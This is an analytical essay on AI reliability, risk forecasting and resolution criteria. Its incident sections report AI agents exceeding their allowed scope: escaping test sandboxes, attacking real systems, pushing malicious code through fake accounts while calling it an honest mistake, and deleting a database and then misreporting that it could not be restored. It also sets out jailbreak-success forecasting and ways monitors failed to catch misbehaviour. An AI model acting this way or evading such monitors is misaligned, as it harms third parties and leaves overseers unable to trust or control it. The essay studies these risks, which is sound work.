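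Suppose the best of 10 requests works 1 time in 10^6, and the best of 100 works 1 time in 10^3. Multiplying the number of requests by ten has halved the exponent. If this continues, the exponent will fall to 1.5 for 1,000 requests, 0.75 for 10,000 and about 0.375 for 100,000, which means the best of 100,000 requests would work about 42 percent of the time. Someone who tried each of the first 100 requests once would probably have seen none of them work.

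The researchers tested the method on requests for information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 requests to forecast the most effective of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes, this figure was 72 percent. The method underestimated the probability 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method based on a bell curve. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they could lead a company to release an unsafe model.

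An estimate that is off by up to a factor of ten can still help determine whether a problem is likely to appear in a thousand requests or a million, but it is too rough for measuring harm precisely. Most of the experiments also measured the chance that a model would produce one particular sentence, although it could give the same information in many other words. A smaller experiment counted any answer containing a key term. In that experiment, the method correctly predicted whether the best request would work more than half the time in 75 percent of cases.

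The forecasts assume that users' requests resemble those in the test, but real attackers change their approach when something fails. They also cover at most a thousandfold increase in requests, far less than the millionfold increase from a thousand to a billion. Even a perfect forecast of what a model will write would not show whether someone could use the information in a laboratory.

Jones and colleagues also applied the method to harmful choices by the model itself, such as seeking power. They used multiple-choice questions, which may be a poor guide to what agents do in practice. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a case in which agents acted against real systems in a small number of test runs.

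### Does every system look dangerous?

One objection to the best-case standard is that it makes every system look dangerous, because enough attempts make almost any success likely. For example, a program that types random characters would eventually write a working exploit. If the exploit were 100 characters long and the program chose from 50 characters, it would need about 10^170 attempts on average, far too many to justify restricting the program.

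Risk also depends on the success rate, the number of attempts people can make and the size of the harm. At $20 per attempt, one success costs an average of $28 if the system succeeds 72 percent of the time, $2,000 at 1 percent and $20 million at one in a million. If a criminal could hire a human expert to do the same job for $50,000, the system would make the attack cheaper only at the first two success rates. A system also adds little danger if attackers already have an equally effective tool.

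The size of the harm matters as much. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Taking over one small company's network would normally fall far short of that. To reach that threshold, an attacker would have to succeed against many companies or against something that many people depend on.

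Evidence from Britain also suggests that ability doesn't immediately turn into harm. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that vendors were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Companies may have fixed flaws before attackers could use them, or the attacks may come later, as the head of the NCSC expects.

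Defenders can also run a model repeatedly, but they need to find every flaw, while an attacker needs only one. If a system has ten serious flaws and defenders have a 95 percent chance of finding each one independently, they will find all ten only about 60 percent of the time. Defenders are better off when the attacker uses a similar model, because it will tend to find the same flaws they have already fixed.

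Companies can't measure everything this way of weighing risk requires. They don't know how many attempts criminals or foreign governments will make, especially once anyone can download a model. For very severe harms, a mistake about the number of attempts could matter more than careful measurement of the success rate. The best-case standard therefore makes sense as a first screen. If skilled testers fail in hundreds of well-funded and varied attempts, a company has good reason to think the danger is low for now. If they succeed even once, the company has to estimate how often attackers would succeed, how many attempts they could make and how much damage they could do.

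## Harms that need dependable performance, and harms that come from failure

One working exploit can do damage by itself, but emptying a bank's accounts or keeping a stolen copy of an AI model running for months takes many steps. One failure may end the attempt, so a rare success at a single step isn't enough.

### Long chains of steps

Suppose a plan has 20 steps and a failure at any of them ruins it. If each step succeeds 90 percent of the time, the whole plan succeeds 12 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step it succeeds 82 percent of the time, and at 50 percent about once in a million tries.

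That calculation allows one attempt at each step. If the system can try each of m steps up to r times, and each attempt has a chance p of success, then:

chance of completing the plan = (1 − (1 − p)^r)^m

With five attempts per step, a system that fails on half its attempts gets through each step 97 percent of the time and completes all 20 steps 53 percent of the time. The need for a dependable system therefore depends on whether the system can repair its failures.

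Some steps don't allow a second attempt. An agent can rerun a program that crashed, but it can't take back an email that made an employee suspicious. If one of the 20 steps allows only a single attempt, the chance of completing the plan falls from 53 to 27 percent. If five do, it falls to 2 percent.

The system also has to know that a step has failed. If it notices four failures out of five and any missed failure ruins the plan, it will complete the plan only 2 percent of the time, even with five attempts per step. This requirement favors the skeptics, since the Princeton researchers found that most agents' confidence was almost no help in telling successes from failures. But how hard it is to notice a failure depends on the work. A hacker usually finds out at once that a password doesn't work, while a spoiled laboratory sample may look fine for weeks.

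### When failures attract attention

Retrying is also risky if someone is watching. Suppose each failure has a probability d of ending the effort, perhaps because a defender notices it and shuts the attacker out. An attempt can succeed, fail and end the effort, or fail and leave the attacker free to try again. If S is the chance of ever succeeding, then:

S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S

Solving for S gives:

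S = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

| Success rate per attempt | d = 0 | d = 1% | d = 10% | d = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 50% | 9% | 2% |
| 10% | 100% | 92% | 53% | 18% |
| 50% | 100% | 99% | 91% | 67% |

With unlimited retries and no consequences for failure, a system that succeeds on 1 percent of its attempts is certain to succeed eventually. If one failure in ten is detected and ends the effort, its chance of ever succeeding falls to 9 percent, and a more dependable system is far more dangerous. At the same rate of detection, a system that succeeds on half its attempts would have a 91 percent chance of getting through each step of a 20-step plan, but only a 15 percent chance of completing all 20.

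These figures are for one attacker. If ten attackers each have an independent 9 percent chance of success, there is a 62 percent chance that at least one succeeds.

A model may also keep trying after someone notices the failure. In July 2026, during a test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project whose developer had nothing to do with the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), an outside developer examined the code and warned that it was malicious. The model then used a fake account to defend the change, called the problem an "honest mistake" and tried to add the code again. It continued until it reached its limit on text. The first warning didn't stop the model, but the reviewers protected the project by continuing to refuse the code.

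### Would failures give warning?

Skeptics can conclude from this that if AI systems are unreliable, failed attempts should come before any large disaster, and people will have time to respond.

The same formula shows when this is true. Suppose that a noticed failure alerts the public but doesn't stop anyone. S is then the chance that the first success comes before any alert. If people notice one failure in ten, a system that succeeds on 1 percent of attempts triggers an alert before its first success 91 percent of the time. For a system that succeeds on half its attempts, that figure falls to 9 percent. The argument is therefore sound for systems that rarely succeed, but it fails as they improve.

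METR's curves give a very rough estimate of how long that takes. If a model completes 1 percent of tasks of a certain length and time horizons double every 3.6 months, models will complete half of those tasks about 10 months later on Ord's constant-hazard curve, or about 2 years later on a logistic curve with a slope of 1. Particular abilities can improve much faster. GPT-5.6 Sol never completed AISI's hardest simulated network, but GPT-6 Astra completed it in every finished run. The pace may also increase. According to Mowshowitz's summary of METR's assessment of Anthropic, METR saw no bottleneck that would stop AI from speeding up AI research further.

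People also have to notice the warnings and act on them, and their record in 2026 was mixed. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the day it found signs of a similar problem. AISI no longer gives models internet access in this kind of test.

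Other warnings took months to come out. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. OpenAI seems to have known about this many months before the public did. One of Anthropic's incidents happened in January, but the company didn't find it until August. The first two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

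A company may also explain a warning away. According to a list of criticisms quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic told Congress that its incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and later walked this back. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the company could have handled the letter better.

The skeptics were right that problems would appear before a catastrophe. But in several of these cases, the people who needed the warning got it only because a company searched its own records and chose to publish what it found.

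### Is risk low because models are undependable?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses, among other things, the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models acting in ways their developers did not intend. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic now rates this risk "low", up from "very low".

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. Examples Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They described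 their review, which relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, as relatively lightweight.

"Limited capabilities" could mean that a model can't do an essential step at all, or that it can do every step but not dependably enough to finish the task. The difference matters because ordinary improvements in reliability would remove the second limit without giving the model any new ability.

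An earlier METR study suggests that the second kind of limit plays some part. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), a summary of the findings, says that agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which they run without their company's permission, but could not have made them highly robust. Starting one takes a single success, whereas keeping it going means avoiding discovery and recovering from problems day after day. Robustness takes more than a high success rate, though, since even a dependable agent might fail to keep a deployment going because it lacks money or computers.

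Anthropic begins its own argument with the claim that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". If this means the ability to do harm unnoticed, dependability matters too, because an agent that often makes mistakes is more likely to give itself away. So it is reasonable to think that a lack of dependability is part of why the risk was low, but this evidence is indirect and doesn't show how much it contributed.

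Any reassurance that rests on models being undependable will disappear as they improve. One limitation Anthropic lists in its report is that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. If they did, the company would have to rely on its safeguards and training, which METR did not consider the main reason for the low risk.

### Accidents without an attacker

Unreliability can also cause harm when nobody intends any. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who had told it not to change anything. It then wrongly reported that he couldn't restore the data. Earlier that year, a Washington Post columnist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for $31 without permission.

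In *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) told the US government that failures like these threaten security even without an attacker or a misaligned model. A company whose agent decides identical refund requests differently, for example, is not enforcing its own policy. The company may also have to pay for the agent's mistakes, as Air Canada did in 2024 after a tribunal held it responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice. When several agents work together, one agent's error can become a premise for the others, which makes the error hard to trace.

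These accidents support the skeptics' view that agents are not dependable, but that is a poor reason to think agents are safe. An agent that fails to finish a task may change nothing, or it may delete a database in the process.

### The 2026 test incidents

The incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026 all happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of secret information. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but because of a misconfiguration they did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three incidents, and Anthropic added the January one in September. The four incidents involved seven runs:

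| Model | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems |
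| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application |

The July review covered 141,006 runs and found six of the seven cases, or about one in every 23,500 runs. Many of those runs may not have had internet access, and the review missed some runs that did, including the one from January, so this rate is not the chance that a model with internet access attacks a real system. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, most of them probably unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as severe.

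The same behavior was common under certain conditions. In Anthropic's replica of the Mythos 5 case, an exercise with no solution inside the permitted network, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30 percent. An average over ordinary runs would have hidden this almost completely. Anthropic did not find it before release either, because its checks had never included an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether the network was real.

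AISI's test also had flawed exercises, but its internet access was deliberate. According to XenoSpectrum, AISI tested seven models in a total of 122 runs and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those 10 to Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in total, which leaves one among GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. The other five models had none in their combined 44 runs, but this is weak evidence that they are safe, because it is compatible with a true rate as high as 7 percent.

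Anthropic had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking, and it found that those on its public Claude Fable 5 model would have stopped its three main incidents, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use. They do show that a model can be dependable in one sense and not in another. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models had the considerable skill and persistence needed to work for between 10 and 34 hours per run and get into real systems, but they couldn't be relied on to stop.

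### Why good behavior has to be dependable

The internal research model stopped its attack after working out that its target was real. In July, Anthropic was cautiously optimistic about this but warned against drawing conclusions from so few cases. It later reran the model from different points in the same transcript, and in most of the reruns the model continued the attack. The one good outcome may have been luck. Like a selected video of an agent booking a flight, it was a best-case demonstration and a poor guide to what the model would do on the next run.

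For good behavior, the demanding standard is therefore the right one. If a system does serious harm in a fraction f of its uses, the chance that N independent uses are all harmless is:

(1 − f)^N

The chance that a system behaves well in all k uses is pass^k, with good behavior counted as success. The chance of at least one harmful use is 1 minus that, which is pass@k with harm counted as success. So people who worry about a system's worst result are asking for the same thing as people who demand that it always behave well.

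If people use a system a billion times a day and it does serious harm once in 10 million uses, it does serious harm 100 times a day. A test of 10,000 uses would have a 99.9 percent chance of finding no serious harm. By the rule of thumb behind METR's 300 tasks, it would take 30 million harmless uses in a row to show that the rate was below 1 in 10 million, and those uses would have to resemble what people do with the system.

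People cause harm too, but copies of a model are more alike than people are. If 10,000 copies of Mythos 5 had faced the situation in Anthropic's replica, about 8,000 would have done something severely harmful. 10,000 security professionals would probably not have made the same mistake in such numbers.

Other industries aim for extremely low rates of serious failure. Rabanser and colleagues note that aviation's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Nobody can fly a new design for 3 billion hours to test it, so engineers analyze how parts fail and add backups. If three systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, and their failures are independent, all three will fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours.

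AI companies can likewise put monitors and other safeguards around a model, so the model alone doesn't have to be nearly perfect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes such changes, including more thorough monitoring and better-secured test environments. In METR's study of the four companies, monitors caught over 80 percent of misbehavior in artificial scenarios. If a harmful plan needed five separate actions, and each independently had a 20 percent chance of going unnoticed, all five would go unnoticed about once in 3,000 tries.

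But the failures may not be independent. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors accepted this, so both errors had the same cause. Anthropic's separate monitors for blocking actions as they happen did catch this behavior reliably.

It is also hard to tell whether newer models have become more dependable in this respect. Both Anthropic and AISI found that the newer models misbehave much less than Mythos 5. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI, according to XenoSpectrum, can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognized the test. In Anthropic's replica, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Running the same test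 more often would measure the 30 percent rate more precisely but wouldn't show what the models would do on a network they believed was real.

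## Writing a test that both sides can accept

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of having an automated research intern. It defined this as a system that works "under human direction" on "well-defined research tasks", including some that would occupy a skilled researcher for a few days. In its November report, agents finished only 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. A supporter and a skeptic could accept every number in both reports and still disagree about whether OpenAI had its intern, because nobody had written down how often an intern must succeed.

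Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had announced the goal in October 2025 with a deadline but no success rate. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and graded itself. Later that month Altman told developers, "We now have an AI research intern" (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*). His statement leaves out "well-defined" and "under human direction", which substantially limit the original definition.

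### Two verdicts on the same intern

OpenAI's claim is correct if the system only has to complete some well-defined tasks that take a few days, with people correcting it along the way. The definition requires no more than that because it uses the word "including".

The claim probably fails under a stricter reading. EconoTimes reports November success rates only for tasks of up to eight hours, so any figure for longer tasks is an extrapolation. A curve of the type METR uses, drawn through the two October rates, implies that agents would finish about 17 percent of tasks that take a person three eight-hour days without help. If more than half of all successes on such tasks involved human help, as OpenAI found for its four-to-eight-hour tasks earlier in the year, agents would finish over a third of them when help was allowed. If attempts were independent, running each task five times would produce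 at least one unaided success on about 61 percent of them.

But the 46 percent success rate doesn't refute OpenAI either, because it includes everything researchers asked for, while the definition covers only well-defined tasks. If 40 of every 100 requests were too vague to count and agents failed all of them, the success rate on the rest would be 77 percent.

It is also unclear how a human intern would do. The Information reports that OpenAI's Noam Brown would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks. That is an opinion from an OpenAI employee, but comparing the agent with an intern is reasonable. An intern who gets stuck and asks a question has also needed an intervention. An agent that finishes 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour tasks alone is better at working independently if interns finish 30 percent without asking anyone, but much worse if they finish 80 percent.

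### What a criterion has to fix

A resolution criterion is the written rule that decides whether a forecast, bet or signpost has come true. For the research intern, it would have to settle at least eight things:

| What to fix | Looser version | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks, and who picks them | Examples that OpenAI chooses | A random sample of researchers' requests |
| Success rate | One success | 80 percent of tasks |
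| Attempts | The best of several | The first one |
| Human help | Corrections at any point | None after the request |
| Cost | No limit | Less than an intern would cost |
| Who checks | OpenAI's own classifier | Outside researchers |
| Failures | OpenAI decides what to publish | OpenAI publishes every result, including uncertain ones |
| Human comparison | None | Interns attempt the same tasks |

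The required success rate, the number of attempts allowed, and the cost limit affect one another. A system with a 20 percent chance of success on each attempt falls far short of an 80 percent standard if it gets only one. With eight independent attempts and someone to pick out the successes, it reaches 83 percent. A criterion that states a success rate but not the number of attempts is therefore almost as vague as one that states neither. A cost limit helps because it also limits the number of attempts.

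Both sides might accept the following test. From a month of OpenAI's research, outside reviewers randomly draw 200 requests that would each take a skilled researcher two to four days. Before seeing any results, they replace requests that are vague or impossible. The agent gets one attempt at each task, a budget of $2,000 and no help. The reviewers grade the work without knowing whether an agent or a person did it, and OpenAI publishes all 200 grades. The goal counts as met if the agent succeeds on at least half the tasks.

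With 200 tasks, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points, so both sides would have to agree in advance on how to interpret a result of 47 percent. For the human comparison, interns would need 600 working days to attempt every task, even if they were as fast as a skilled researcher. Giving them only 40 of the tasks would take 120 days, but the margin of error on their success rate would be about 15 points.

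OpenAI has another chance to set the terms of a test in advance. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes Altman as wanting a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He said he would rather define what that means than try to satisfy everyone with a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. If the company publishes the test's terms and a success rate well before the deadline, nobody will have to argue about them afterward.

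### How existing bets are worded

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes a bet that Marcus made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. If AI can do at least 8 of 10 tasks by the end of 2027, Brundage wins and Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000.

Much of the wording calls for dependable success. AI has to "reliably" answer questions about new novels and "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines". A later clarification sets a success rate for only one task, translating published proofs into a form that a computer can check, where AI must succeed on 20 papers out of 20. A system that succeeds on 96.6 percent of such papers would have an even chance of passing. For the other tasks, a panel of judges with broad discretion decides what "reliably" means.

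Another clause, however, makes the bet about whether the tasks are feasible at a modest cost, which Marcus and Brundage put at around $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. If that budget covers all 20 papers and an attempt costs $50, a system could try each paper 1,000 times. If it could always recognize a correct translation, a system that succeeds on 1 percent of independent attempts would have a 99.9 percent chance of passing all 20. The judges could reasonably call this either dependable success or a brute-force search.

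Brundage also can't win on everyday abilities alone. Three of the ten tasks are Pulitzer-caliber books, Oscar-caliber screenplays and Nobel-caliber discoveries, so AI must do at least one of these to reach eight. A single success might be enough for these tasks, but it must come with "little or no human involvement". If someone submitted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the judges would have to decide how much Alpöge's guidance matters and whether a proof counts as a scientific discovery. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* stood at 83 percent for Marcus in early 2025.

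A better-known Metaculus question, about when the first general AI system will be announced, mixes the two standards within a single condition. The system must "reliably" pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell it apart from a person, but one demonstration is enough. On a set of programming problems, only the system's first answer to each counts, and at least 90 percent of those answers must be right. A system that is dependable at programming but passed the Turing test once by luck could therefore resolve the question.

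*AI 2027* describes a "superhuman coder" that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. This definition doesn't include a success rate for each task. The accompanying forecast supplies one by using time horizons at 80 percent success. A company whose agents fail one task in five might agree that they have reached the forecast horizon and still doubt that they can do every task its best engineer does.

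Other forecasters include numerical thresholds in the question. Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, describes a system that enforces the touch-move rule in chess, which requires players to move any piece they deliberately touch. The system must miss fewer than 1 percent of blatant violations and, in ambiguous cases, give a reasonable justification more than 90 percent of the time. Khoja also gave a 90 percent probability that agents would do eight-hour software tasks at a success rate of at least 50 percent by the end of March 2027. METR's result for Mythos settled this more than ten months early. Marcus can still object that 50 percent is a low bar, but he has to accept that the forecast was correct.

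### A threshold without a success rate

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI that doesn't depend on how often AI succeeds at tasks. According to Cotra, Anthropic will have met the threshold when it sees, or expects to see, its models' capabilities improve at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, plausibly because AI is automating that research. An agent that fails most of the time can still contribute to meeting the threshold if it speeds up research enough overall.

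This suits the risk Anthropic is concerned about, but measuring a rate of progress proved just as contentious as counting successes. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same report put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. By early November Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thought it already had.

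The difference between 1.97 and 2 is negligible when METR's confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. The choice of baseline could easily matter more. METR compared the year to October 2026 with the previous twelve months, but the policy refers to a time before AI was contributing much. If AI had already made progress 10 percent faster in those twelve months, METR's estimate of 1.9 would rise to 2.1.

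Anthropic could remove some of the ambiguity by naming the index, the baseline years and the part of the confidence interval that has to be above 2. In October, the company was just short of the threshold if the best estimate has to be above 2, but had crossed it if the interval only has to include 2. The latter, more cautious rule makes sense for an early warning, because a false alarm probably does less harm than a missed warning. The words "or expects" and "plausibly" suggest that Anthropic intended something like this rule.

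### Moving the goalposts

Each side accuses the other of changing the test after seeing the result. Skeptics can do this by raising the standard once a system has met it. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program that could beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1996, after the computer Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, Hofstadter said he used to think chess required thought and now realized it didn't. He changed his mind about what winning at chess would show, but he said so openly, and he was right that Deep Blue could do little besides play chess.

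Marcus's complaint in May 2026 that 50 percent success is a low bar repeats an earlier demand for dependability. His 2024 bet already included the word "reliably", months before METR published its first chart. But he has not said what success rate counts as reliable, so he could accept 80 percent this year and insist on 99 percent next year.

Marcus has also required more tasks over time. Marcus (2022) offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that counted AI as AGI if it met at least three of five conditions. Four of the five reappeared in the 2024 bet with Brundage, which left out cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen because it involves robots. A system that did those four things would have passed the 2022 test but would be four tasks short of the eight required in 2024. The newer bet is therefore harder, though Brundage agreed to it and Marcus accepted an easier version of the task about proofs. Marcus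 would be moving the goalposts if a system passed the 2022 test and he used the 2024 list to deny that it had.

Proponents commonly mistake a promising demonstration for the ability they predicted. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader that image generators would be able to follow complicated descriptions within three years. They agreed on five descriptions and ten images for each, and Alexander would win if at least one of the ten was correct for three of the five. This was a best-case standard with a fixed number of attempts. Three months later he announced that he had won with images from a Google model. Readers objected that the images still had details wrong, and he accepted that he had declared victory too early. He won with a newer model in 2025. The two sides had needed to agree on who would check the images as well as on the number of attempts.

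OpenAI's research intern doesn't fit this pattern exactly. The company published the share of successes that needed human help, which someone passing off a demonstration as a dependable ability would have left out. The standard for success was also too vague to raise or lower. Someone can change a standard honestly by saying what the old test would have shown, conceding that the forecast came true if it did, and publishing the new test before the next result. Anthropic (2026) came close to this in April, when it clarified the wording of its research threshold after readers found it unclear. It listed the change in a public log, so anyone can check its view that the substance stayed much the same.

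### Separate thresholds for first and routine success

Much of the dispute would disappear if developers published the whole curve of success against difficulty. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* already defines a time horizon for any success rate, so a reader who cares about 80 percent needn't argue with one who cares about 50. OpenAI's results for two lengths of task are a start. A curve for each number of attempts would be better, since someone worried about attackers would want to know the success rate after 100 tries. But a curve doesn't settle a bet, and it shows little about very high success rates unless the developer has run hundreds of tasks at each length.

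Forecasters can settle more of their disagreement by setting two thresholds for the same tasks. For example, first success could mean that agents complete 10 percent of three-day tasks without help, and routine success could mean that they complete 80 percent. A proponent could then be right about when agents reach the first threshold and a skeptic about when they reach the second, without either having to accept the other's definition of "can".

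The time between the two dates depends on how fast time horizons grow. On METR's logistic curve with a slope of 1, multiplying the horizon by some factor multiplies the odds of success on a given task by the same factor. The odds are 1 to 9 at 10 percent success and 4 to 1 at 80 percent, which is a 36-fold difference, or about 5.2 doublings:

lag = doubling time × log₂(36)

The lag is 3 years if the doubling time is 7 months, and about 19 months if it is 3.6 months. A shallower curve with a slope of 0.6 would make both lags two-thirds longer.

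### Are the lags getting shorter?

Nobody seems to have collected past lags systematically, but METR's results allow two rough comparisons of when models reached 50 and 80 percent success. For one-hour software tasks, the lag was a little over 11 months, from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the release of Claude Opus 4.6. For tasks of a little over two hours, it was at most 9 months, from GPT-5 to Claude Mythos Preview. At the earlier pace, with task length doubling every 7 months, the same curve would have implied a lag of about 14 months.

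The lag on these tasks seems to have shrunk, and faster growth in horizons is enough to explain it. In METR's original paper, the doubling times at 50 and 80 percent success were almost identical, so the lag was roughly constant until then. But two comparisons are weak evidence of a trend, and the 80 percent figures depend partly on the shape of the fitted curve.

OpenAI's internal figures give a longer estimate for everyday research. Between March and October, the odds of unaided success rose 2.9-fold on two-to-four-hour tasks and 3.6-fold on four-to-eight-hour tasks. If the odds kept rising at those rates, the success rate for both groups would reach 80 percent around September 2027. For the shorter tasks, the rise from 23 to 80 percent would take about a year and a half. The agents themselves could be improving more slowly than this, since researchers may have become better at choosing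 what to delegate.

Outside software development, the lag between a first success and dependable success varies too much for any general rule. On AISI's hardest simulated network, models went straight from no successes to success in every completed run. Self-driving cars took 25 years to go from the trips of 1995 to a public service without drivers. That service had to meet a far stricter standard than 80 percent success, and engineers couldn't discard the failures.

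Recording both dates would turn the argument about reliability into a forecast that can be proved wrong. METR first measured a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. Anyone who thinks dependable performance now follows within a year should expect METR to measure an 80 percent horizon of 12 hours on comparable tasks by February 2027. A skeptic who thinks the final gains in reliability come much more slowly could bet against that, or could accept it and bet that a 99 percent horizon of 12 hours will take until 2035.
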